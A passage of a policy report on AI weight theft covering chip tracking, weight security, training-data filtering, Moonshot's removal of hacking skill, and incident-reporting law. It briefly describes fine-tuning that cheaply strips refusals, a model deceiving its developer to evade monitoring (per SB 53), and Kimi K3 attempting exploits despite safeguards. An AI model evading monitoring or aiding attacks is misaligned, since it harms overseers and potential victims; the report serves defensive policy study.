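Inference is also easy to spread out. Training a large model requires constant communication between chips, but two agents working on different tasks don't need to communicate. Someone could split the 200,000 chips among 2,000 buildings, and the 100 chips in each building would together draw about 70 kilowatts. Volunteer networks such as Petals can even split one request among computers in different places. Ord points out that this makes it harder for governments to find advanced AI by watching the largest data centres. So the growth in inference would make stolen weights more expensive to use, but it would also make their use harder to detect.

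Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can follow the chips from the factory. That depends on the factories being in cooperative countries. A state that makes its own chips is outside the registry, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that stricter export controls might speed up China's chip industry. A state with a limited supply would still have to take chips away from other work to run a stolen model on a large scale, which is a real drawback but wouldn't prevent it from doing so. Ansari also warns that governments have limited time, because chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated. If on-chip meters take up to eight years to develop and spread, many of the relevant chips by then could come from factories that never agreed to install them.

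### When someone breaks into the meters

A regime designed for leaks has to assume that some of the control system's own secrets, such as the private keys in the chips, will leak too. If extracting a key takes skilled work on each chip, a smuggler with 5,000 chips would need a long time to extract all the keys, though a flaw common to all the chips would make it much quicker.

A licence system concentrates risk in the issuer. In Petrie's design, each chip holds only a public key, which can't be used to forge licences, and the issuer holds the private key. Someone who stole the private key might be able to license every chip of that design. The manufacturer permanently fixes the public key in the chip's memory, so the issuer couldn't easily switch chips already in use to a new key. An intruder might also take the licensing service offline, and honest owners' chips would then stop when their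 allowance ran out. NIST's policy engine has the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

The cheapest way to meter compute is to use the counters already built into H100s, which track operations, memory use and power. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and people can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers them adequate for domestic rules that cloud providers are willing to follow, but weak against anyone who wants to cheat.

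Ansari doesn't think any meter can be tamper-proof against a state, and argues for making meters tamper-evident instead, like the equipment that nuclear inspectors use. A seal can't stop a government from opening a box, but it shows that somebody opened it. Tamper-evident meters suit a system designed to withstand breaches, provided that inspectors visit often enough and can act on a broken seal. Inspectors can also compare meter readings with evidence from other sources, as Baker and colleagues propose for treaties. However, they wouldn't have access to a thief who runs the model in secret.

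### The case for guarding weights in a few places

Scher and Thiergart see secrecy as more important than this approach implies. They consider how one government could verify another's use of a powerful model, for example that nobody uses it to make weapons, or that certain safety checks always run alongside it. The inspectors would have to know about every running copy, and every copy would need the required oversight, because one hidden copy is enough to make the assurance false.

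Their preferred solution is to confine the weights to a few closely monitored data centres, secure enough to stop even insiders from the country that runs them. If the weights never leave, inspectors know where every copy is. They list strong weight security among the measures that need an early start, and say "this may be the only chance to monitor inference".

Scher and Thiergart examine three other options. Developers could encrypt weights so that only approved chips can read them, but those chips may not be secure enough. A monitored data centre could perform one small, indispensable part of the model's computation while the rest runs anywhere. This would work only if outsiders couldn't reproduce the missing part, and a thief with the complete weights presumably could. Finally, nearly all the AI chips in the world could be made to run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart estimate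 that this would take two to six years, and they doubt that it could give a strong guarantee, because some chips would always be outside the system.

The chip calculation supports them, because good enough chip records might make a regulator fairly confident that nobody is running a million copies of a stolen agent, but not that nobody is running a hundred. If a hundred agents could do intolerable harm, controlling scale is no substitute for keeping the weights secure. The argument for redesigning rules around leaks depends on the premise that some other control works without secrecy, and that premise would be false for that model.

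Their solution needs security that doesn't exist yet. They estimate that confining weights to registered data centres would take one to five years, and warn that protection against the most capable states could take many years. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below RAND's level 3, well short of that. Confining weights is the only chance to monitor all inference, and it may be a poor one, but counting chips would still be no better at finding small groups.

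Their argument is weaker for harms that need mass use, because a regulator can miss thousands of small copies and still prevent the large deployment. Scher and Thiergart also don't treat the two approaches as competing, since the same list of early measures includes tracking existing chips and the factories that make new ones.

### What monitoring would cost in privacy

Records of chip-hours show roughly how much computing a customer does, but records of individual requests can reveal a patient's symptoms or a company's plans. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether privacy law, including the EU's, permits as much monitoring as enforcement would need. Google already logs prompts and responses for 60 days when customers use certain powerful models on its cloud, including Claude Mythos, regardless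 of how the model's developer handles its own data.

It may also be unclear whose rules apply. Someone in one country can send a request to a company based in a second, which handles it in a third on chips designed in a fourth. Ansari notes that countries with little computing power of their own may be able to influence AI only at this stage, so they have more reason than most to want a say in how it works.

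Regulators can reduce the intrusion by collecting totals instead of content, as Egan and Heim propose, and by applying the rules only to very large customers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest building AI data centres apart from other computing, so that inspectors see less unrelated activity. But regulators can't use totals to tell a fraud operation from a hospital that uses the same number of chips. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch the hundred agents in the example would mean watching everyone with 20 chips, including university laboratories and small companies. Even then, a thief who owned the machines could stay off the register.

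## Limiting what a stolen model can do

Regulators may never notice a stolen model running on 20 chips, so the copy's abilities matter. A developer can apply least privilege to the model by leaving dangerous abilities out of the weights or by making the weights useless on other people's machines.

### Why refusals don't protect a stolen copy

Most commercial models are protected by interface filters, which a thief leaves behind, and by trained refusals, which don't remove the underlying ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. A little more training revives the hidden ability, which is probably why training on ten examples was enough to undo Llama 2's safety training.

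Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such treatment. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small update to the weights). Özcan and colleagues consider one method, Tampering Attack Resistance, promising but at an early stage. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their tests, partly because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

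Some models rarely refuse harmful requests in the first place. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Fine-tuning can't revive knowledge that a model never had, so a thief would have to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard that would be, using biology texts that stand in for information useful in a biological attack. Their filter had two stages:

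1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped everything the program had flagged. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training took.

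O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. They tested the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test, after removing the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the original test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

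To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but made no difference to the filtered models.

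But the attack needed only two Nvidia H200 chips for about 17 hours, and the text it used came to less than a thousandth of the models' training data. Anyone able to run a stolen leading model could do much more training than that. A thief could even collect everything the filter had removed and train the model on it. If those documents were of average length, this would cost far more than the $0.20 it takes to remove refusals, but only about 8% as much as the original training.

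The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the test measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts.

A thief may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. A capable model can still help by explaining the paper and combining it with others. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the abstracts, so filtering and circuit breaking work better together. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract, and someone with stolen weights can do both.

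O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill

Facts about a virus appear in particular documents, which a filter can find. Hacking skill is harder to separate from the rest of a model's training, because finding a flaw to exploit is much like finding a bug to fix. In a rare case, Moonshot removed such material from a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and published the effect.

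*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software as its later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

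The released model solved 81% of these tasks, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point increase, or about a sixth.

The effect may have been small because hacking skill comes with coding skill, or because Moonshot filtered so late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, which had already learned from whatever security material was in its training data. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations or show how much training would restore the missing 9.5 points. Separating the explanations would require training a large model from scratch without the material, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their small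 ones.

The filtered model is still good at cyberattacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot had the modest aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It probably succeeded, since stronger closed models exist and, by Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test. This standard is sensible for publishing a model, because an attacker who can't get a skill from one public model may find it in another. It is less useful for a company whose private model is ahead of everyone else's, because a thief couldn't get the same skill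 elsewhere.

Moonshot also had to train the unfiltered 90.5% model to make its comparison. If it kept that model, someone who broke into its servers could steal it. Filtering limits the harm from theft only if the developer deletes the unfiltered weights or guards them better than the ones it uses every day.

### Tying the weights to particular machines

A developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability in its model can try to make a stolen copy unreadable. But a chip needs the actual numbers to run the model, so the weights must be readable somewhere. The main hardware measures differ in where they allow this.

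| Measure | Thief it could stop | Where readable weights remain | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Someone who copies a disk or backup | Memory of each server running the model | Ordinary practice |
| Confidential computing | An intruder who controls the server | Protected area of the processor | On sale, but hard to use for large models |
| Model locking with a third-party key | An intruder who has all the developer's stored files and keys | Any machine that has used the key | Proposed |
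| Secure weight module | Someone who can also handle the hardware | Inside a sealed device | Still to be designed and built |

Confidential computing uses the trusted execution environments that Gomes describes. Before a chip receives the key to the weights, it sends a key server a signed statement of the software it is running. The key server releases the key only if that software is approved. An intruder who has taken over the host machine's operating system sees only encrypted data. But the intruder may be able to get a malicious program onto the approved list or exploit one of the many flaws in such chips.

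Model locking means a model won't run without a particular key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes it among hardware controls for an international pause in AI development, and acknowledges that not all of these are ready to deploy. If an independent body held the key, a developer could avoid CISA's mistake of keeping its keys in the same environment as the data. The body could also refuse to unlock the model on an unfamiliar machine after a theft. However, it could do nothing about a copy taken from a machine after decryption. The body would also become a target, and an outage there could stop the developer's whole service. Splitting the key among several holders, as regulators could split a filing, would reduce both risks.

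A secure weight module would be a purpose-built, tamper-resistant device for holding weights. More than 20 experts and officials helped identify and rank the most important work in AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing came fourth and the module eighth, both behind a national strategy to deter theft by other states. The ranking was by importance, so it isn't evidence that either measure would work. Size is one practical problem, since a model that fills 25 chips would need either a module large enough to enclose them all or several modules with encrypted links between them.

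All of these measures suit a finished model better than one in training, because during training thousands of chips keep changing the weights and researchers want to examine them. None of the measures prevents distillation. They would be most useful once a developer starts sending copies of the model to outside data centres, where it has less control over the staff and the machines.

### Assessing a model as though its weights will be public

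If developers cannot rely on filtering or hardware, they could assume that everyone will eventually have any model they build, and decide what to build accordingly. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only as openly as its demonstrated safety allows. They are writing about models that a company wants to publish. A thief might also publish models that a company means to keep private, so extending the test to those models is an inference from the assumption that weights will leak.

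OpenAI provided a precedent for the test in 2025, when it announced that it would check a planned open-weight model against its internal framework for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It later delayed the release, citing safety concerns. To test a private model, the testers would need the weights and a budget that a thief could realistically have. They would train away the refusals, fine-tune the model on dangerous material, and give it documents and search tools, since O'Brien and colleagues found that this combination defeated every defence they tried.

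The assessment is harder to do before training because there is no model to test. A developer could extrapolate from its previous model, but an extrapolation from K3's 33.3% might have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro. Testing at intervals during training seems safer. Moonshot saw hacking skill rise steadily, so it had a chance to stop training or change the data.

Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic kept private because of its hacking skill, would surely have failed a test of whether a stolen copy would be dangerous, since criminals could have used it to write exploits. But the partners in Project Glasswing wanted the model for that skill, so removing the skill would have defeated the project's purpose. Anthropic could have waited until its security could stop a determined state, but by its own account it had still not reached that level in August. It could also have deleted the model,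 but defenders would then have lost their head start. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so deletion would have gained little time unless other developers had also held back.

Banning every model that would be too dangerous if its weights were published would be too strict, because it treats theft as certain. Suppose a model's hacking skill is worth $3 billion to defenders but would cause $10 billion of damage if someone stole the weights. At a 20% chance of theft, the expected damage is $2 billion, so the skill is worth keeping, but it wouldn't be if theft were certain. Nobody knows the chance of theft for any model, and estimates of the damage would be at least as uncertain, so a developer could easily choose figures that justified what it already wanted to do. Assuming the weights will be published removes the need to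 guess the chance of theft. That assumption seems right for harms society could not recover from, such as an engineered pandemic, but excessive for fraud or ordinary hacking.

On a simple reckoning with the same figures, partial filtering makes sense only when it reduces a skill's danger after a theft by a larger proportion than its value to defenders. Moonshot's cuts lowered the exploit score by about a tenth. If they also reduced both the danger and the value by a tenth, they would cost defenders $300 million and, at a 20% chance of theft, prevent only $200 million of expected damage. If theft were certain, they would prevent $1 billion, but removing the whole skill would be better still.

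Dangerous biology probably meets that condition better than hacking, because few customers need the material and a developer can supply it to them separately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in a database that a hosted model can consult only for trusted users. The developer could then keep the weights and the database on different parts of the network, so that someone who stole only the weights would have to find the documents elsewhere. Filtering would still make the model less useful to some researchers, quite possibly including virologists. When O'Brien and colleagues checked that filtering had not harmed general knowledge, they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the dangerous ones.

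Defenders and attackers often need the same hacking abilities. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, China's draft export controls, proposed in October 2026, would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware but only restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A developer can't separate these abilities as easily within one set of weights.

An AI company could train two models. The ordinary one, with as much hacking knowledge removed as possible, would run in many data centres. The stronger one would run on a few well-guarded machines for vetted defenders, so a thief would have to break into the best-protected part of the company to get the more dangerous weights. Training two models would cost more, and vetting tends to favour large companies over the small teams and volunteers who maintain much of the world's older software. Moonshot similarly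 argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own neglected systems.

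## Obligations that begin when a compromise is suspected

Someone may steal a developer's most dangerous weights, however carefully it guards them. A compromise trigger is a defined event, such as suspected theft of weights, that brings a legal duty into force. A duty to prevent theft, by contrast, applies all the time, and officials enforce it by judging whether the company's security was good enough. After a theft, that judgment matters for fines and lawsuits but doesn't establish what anyone must do next. A rule with a compromise trigger can, if it specifies the event, how sure the company must be that it has happened, who must act and how soon.

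### Whether theft alone counts

California and New York both require AI developers to report certain incidents, but a theft of weights is not one of them until it causes serious harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's act in an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a leading model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
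2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The act means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under this act, a developer must report a model that tricks its monitors even if nobody is injured, but it does not have to report a spy who copies the same model and takes it abroad unless an injury follows. Criminals could even use a stolen model to take $300 million from banks, and the developer would have nothing to report if nobody was hurt. An injury might come a year later in another country, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved.

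When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so in most thefts of weights it doesn't take effect until somebody has been hurt.

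The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same four categories. Developers must report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough for "a reasonable belief" that it has. This wording would suit a compromise trigger well because it doesn't require proof. But under the Act, the developer must have reason to believe that the injury occurred as well as the theft.

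New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. Under that State Senate bill, theft or escape of a model's weights was itself a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes the bill's main provisions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026. The amendment replaced the broader trigger with California's wording. Companies now follow the same definition in both states, and a theft may go unreported in either.

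A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required reports within 72 hours and a way to shut models down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement and extended the reporting deadline.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of a model does not clearly qualify by itself.

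The Code of Practice closes this gap for the companies that sign it. Under the Code, copying weights out of a company is a serious cybersecurity breach, and signatories must send a first report within five days of learning of it. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, since the thief still has the copy. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, while the Code, which is voluntary, requires extensive security measures.

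| Rule | Does theft of weights alone count? | Who hears of it | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Not clearly | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
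| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Five days after learning of it |

### Reporting in hours, days and weeks

Europe's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, spreads its deadlines out. It covers organisations such as hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, but does not list AI developers as a category. An incident counts if it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others, so nobody has to wait for the harm. Under Article 23, the victim reports to a national response team or authority in three steps:

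1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, it sends an early warning. This covers whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
2. Within 72 hours, it gives a first assessment of the damage and any technical signs of the intrusion that others could look for.
3. Within a month of the second step, it explains the probable cause and what it has done about it. If the incident is still going on, it sends a progress report instead and the final report later.

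These stages match what a victim is likely to know at each point. Fireworks AI could have reported the misuse of its credentials on the first day, but it took about a month to learn that the intruders had reached weights. A single report after 15 days would have come too late to serve as a warning and would still have lacked the most important fact.

California and New York ask the developer for one short report that gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but neither state's act requires it to. Officials would also need to know whether the thief has the complete model and what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

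### What shutdown and rollback cannot reach

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes five groups of measures a developer can use to control a dangerous model on its own servers. The developer can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features such as fine-tuning, forbid risky applications, or shut the model down. The paper also borrows a four-step process from cybersecurity, in which the developer prepares, monitors the model, acts on an incident, and then restores service and learns from what happened.

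These tools affect only the copies on the developer's machines. The developer can roll a model back by sending all new customer requests to an older version, but this doesn't change a stolen copy. O'Brien, Ee and Williams write that their corrections work only while the organisation controls access to the model, and they leave the problem of stolen weights to security experts.

One of their invented cases shows how a leak at one company can become an emergency at another. The weights of a fairly capable model leak, and people use it to devise attacks that get past the filters on a second company's stronger model. The second company cannot recall the leaked model, so it withdraws its own model from all customers. Before restoring service, it gets a copy of the leaked model and trains its defences against it. A company that loses its weights should therefore warn its competitors as well as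 the government.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider how the US government could respond to several AI emergencies. If a model threatened to escape human control, they propose that the government halt its development, secure the weights and gather experts within 48 hours. They discuss how to detect and prevent the theft of weights, but offer no comparable plan for responding to it. They write that once weights have spread, "the federal government has few options", so they want most preparation to go into preventing theft. That priority seems right, but officials still need a plan for when prevention fails.

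### A design in four stages

Plain entries in the design below adapt measures proposed by Wasil and colleagues; by O'Brien, Ee and Williams; and by Gekker and colleagues. They often had other emergencies in mind. Entries in italics are inferences from the assumption that weights will leak. "Likely targets" are organisations that a thief might use the model against, such as hospitals, banks and the maintainers of widely used software.

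| Stage | Developer | Government | Cloud providers | Likely targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | List who can reach the weights and where they run; rehearse a theft | Staff a hotline; write a plan; hold drills | Agree on a playbook with developers and a direct line to police | *Name a contact; keep tested backups* |
| Suspicion | Stop further copying; *keep all logs; call the hotline within 24 hours* | Put one agency in charge; search intelligence for signs of a theft | *Save records of the traffic* | *No duties yet* |
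| Confirmation | *Within 72 hours, report what the model can do without safeguards* | Contact foreign governments; *warn targets* | Report very large new customers | *Fix known flaws quickly; watch for attacks* |
| Evidence of use | Use its own copy to improve defences | Order providers to shut down copies within reach | Close the accounts running the copy | *Report attacks; restore from backups* |

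Much of the preparation is ordinary record-keeping. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want a developer to record which organisations use a model, which of them hold the full weights, and where it runs. Without this list, investigators would spend the first days after a theft finding out which copies existed. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to tell the government who owned and possessed their weights.

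Officials have to prepare too. Wasil and colleagues describe a government employee who receives a worrying report about a model and doesn't know whom to tell, and a senior official who doesn't understand why the report matters. They propose training the people who answer the hotline, writing short guides with the phone numbers of AI companies, computing providers and security agencies, and holding regular drills, since practice may reveal problems in a plan that looks sound.

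Finding the stolen copy is probably the weakest part of the design. Cloud providers can act only on copies that run on their machines. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest that providers report or check new customers who rent more than, say, 1,000 chips for three months, but this would miss a thief who needed only 20 chips. A developer could also give providers a hash of the stolen weights file to search for, but a thief could defeat this by changing a single number in the file.

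### What governments and companies have adopted

Lawmakers have since adopted parts of two early proposals, *AI Emergency Preparedness* and *Deployment corrections*. California and New York require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Both also accept incident reports from the public, which partly serves the purpose of a hotline. New York will require each large developer to name three contacts for officials' questions. In Europe, AI Office investigators may interview company staff, as Wasil and colleagues wanted American officials to do regularly.

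Neither state act requires drills, and SB 1047, which contained the shutdown requirement, did not become law. Still, Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours.

In their July 2026 agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues found that existing plans for responding to incidents cover data leaks and privacy breaches fairly well, but model theft falls "largely outside existing frameworks". Companies lack clear ways to detect a theft, identify the thief or repair the damage. Channels for sharing warnings also don't reliably carry news of AI incidents between competing companies, so one developer may suffer an attack that another has already seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps leading companies coordinate, but not all of them take part.

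The experts behind the agenda ranked response plans third among its priorities for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues want companies to rehearse a model theft and to have separate playbooks for those who build models, those who run them and those whom attackers target. Each playbook should state who may take disruptive steps such as disconnecting a server. Some of the agenda's contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, so they would benefit if more companies bought such help. The gap in planning is still plausible. The agenda's own list of steps for a model's provider includes retraining the model, cutting off access and returning to an earlier version, none of which affects a stolen copy.

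### One theft from start to finish

Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which an American company has built a model that speeds up its AI research about tenfold. The company doesn't think its safeguards are ready, so it plans to pause development for at least a few months. Intelligence agencies have seen signs that foreign governments know about the model. Then a foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. The dates and quantities below are invented.

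The company has prepared by listing everyone who can copy the weights and rehearsing its response to a theft with the government. Its night-shift security manager is allowed to disconnect the machines that hold the model without asking anyone. In a similar example from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, a security team shuts down a model at around 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, because the company's playbook allows it.

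The model is two terabytes. The insider copies 100 gigabytes a night to avoid setting off an alarm, so copying the whole model takes 20 nights. The next morning, day 1 of the response, an analyst looking through a month of logs notices the pattern. The manager disconnects the machines and suspends the routine deletion of logs. The manager also calls the government hotline, using a phone outside the company's network because an intruder may be reading company email.

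This is too late to stop the theft, but acting on an earlier suspicion could have stopped it. If the manager had cut the connection after the twelfth night, the thief would have had only 60% of the file, which probably wouldn't work without expensive retraining. Waiting nine more days for proof would have let the thief finish. O'Brien, Ee and Williams suggest automating responses where people would be too slow.

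**Confirmation.** On day 9, investigators establish that the complete file reached a server abroad. Nobody has been hurt, so neither California nor New York would require a report. A company that had signed the EU's Code would have to send one within five days of learning of the theft. Under the staged design, the company has until day 12 to tell the US government what the model can do without safeguards, so that officials know whom to warn.

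The company has nothing to roll back, since it hasn't released the model. The theft also undermines its decision to stop development. Wasil and colleagues expect the foreign power to use the model to build stronger ones, and either lose control of them or use them to attack other countries. American officials would face pressure to let the company resume development before its safeguards were ready. An agreement with the foreign power might prevent this, but it would have to include everyone who had a copy by then.

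On day 70, a cloud provider reports a new customer that has rented 3,000 chips through a shell company. An informant tells the government that the customer is running the stolen model, and officials order the provider to close the account. The foreign power keeps running the model in its own data centres, but software maintainers have had about two months to look for flaws the model could exploit. Under current state law, they might have had no warning.

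### Thefts that nobody detects

Obligations that begin when a compromise is suspected have no effect if nobody suspects one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, who are also the most likely to leave no trace. Some developers have made no public commitment on security.

The best remedy is probably to start some duties on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has detected a theft. For instance, three months after finishing a highly capable model, a developer could be required to hire outside investigators to search its logs for signs of copying. It could also be required to give officials its tests of the model without safeguards, as it would be after a confirmed theft. The date shouldn't be much later, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, and after a year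 a thief could probably download a model as good as the stolen one.

A fixed date does not help find the thief, and it requires companies to do work for models that nobody has stolen, so it should apply only to the few models that would be very dangerous in a thief's hands. Regular interviews with employees, which Wasil and colleagues recommend for other reasons, might also reveal suspicions that never reached a company's managers.

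### False alarms

If duties begin on suspicion, most of the events that trigger them will be false alarms. Suppose ten developers each have 50 suspicious events a year, and one of the 500 is a real theft. The hotline would receive about ten calls a week, which a small staff could handle. But if every call led to a warning for hospitals and banks, they would receive 499 false warnings for each real one and would soon stop reading them.

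Early duties should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse. Saving logs and making a phone call are a small burden even if the company does both every week. O'Brien, Ee and Williams similarly recommend a low threshold for mild responses and a high one for drastic responses such as a shutdown, and they warn that staff who see too many alarms start to assume each one is false. The duties could also lapse after 30 days unless investigators find more evidence. Otherwise, a company might keep its customers' data indefinitely because it forgot to close an old case.

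Disconnecting the weights is harder to fit into this scheme because it could interrupt the company's service. A developer can reduce the disruption by designing its systems so that it can block copying of the weights while the model keeps answering customers. It would need to build in this ability before the first alarm.

### Companies that hide a theft

A company that discovers a theft may lose customers by admitting it. Under the California and New York acts, it can often keep quiet legally, because a theft without serious harm isn't a reportable incident. But both acts forbid materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so it would take a legal risk if it kept advertising its security as excellent.

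Even with a broader trigger, New York's penalty would be too small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a company a large developer under the act. Suppose that admitting a theft would cost the company $100 million in lost business, and that a hidden theft has a 30% chance of coming out later, which would cost the same $100 million plus the penalty. The expected cost of hiding the theft is then 0.3 × ($100 million + $1 million), or about $30 million. The penalty would have to exceed $233 million before admitting the theft cost less than hiding it.

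Confidential reporting changes this calculation more easily than a huge fine. If the company could tell the government without telling its customers, and expected to lose only $20 million by doing so, reporting the compromise would cost less than hiding it, even with no penalty for hiding it. Both states already exempt incident reports from public records requests.

Gekker and colleagues also want legal protection for companies that report in good faith. NIS2 offers a limited form of this, since notifying does not in itself increase the company's liability. A stronger version would reduce penalties for poor security if the company reported within 24 hours, and increase them if it hid the theft. Some penalty should remain even for companies that report, or they would have less reason to prevent theft. Cloud providers and employees should be able to report independently, so that managers who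 wanted to hide a theft would need many other people to stay silent.

### Notices that inform the thief

Reporting a theft can also alert the thief. If a company announces that somebody copied its weights through a particular employee's account, the thief learns which account is no longer safe and can delete evidence elsewhere. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that it is sometimes better to let an attacker think nobody has noticed, so that defenders can find out who the attacker is and what they want.

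Watching quietly makes sense only if the thief can't do much more damage in the meantime. If the thief is still copying the model, the company should stop the copying even though the thief will notice. If the thief already has the whole model, investigators lose less by waiting. The first call to the hotline should reveal very little, perhaps only the model's name and that the company suspects a theft. Investigators can give the technical details to a few officials in person.

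Organizations likely to be attacked with a stolen model can often protect themselves without knowing about the theft. Officials could tell hospitals to fix a particular software flaw within a week, as they already do for ordinary flaws, without mentioning the model. A warning to every hospital in the country would also reach the thief, but it would reveal less than an announcement of the theft.

Secrecy of this kind needs a time limit, because both the company and the government may find it convenient to say nothing. A rule could require public notice after 90 days unless a judge or an independent official agreed to a delay. The states' annual reports would not be enough, because they give only anonymised totals and New York's first is not due until January 2028. Officials might also be tempted to leave out a theft, because so few companies build leading models that reporting even one might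 identify the victim.

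## How much preventing theft is still worth

A government that expects thieves to steal AI models can pay for better security, or it can help hospitals, banks and software makers prepare for what the thieves might do. The main writers on preparation still want models protected. They disagree with advocates of secrecy about how long secrecy can keep a dangerous ability from criminals, and therefore about how much to rely on it.

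### Toner's case for using the delay

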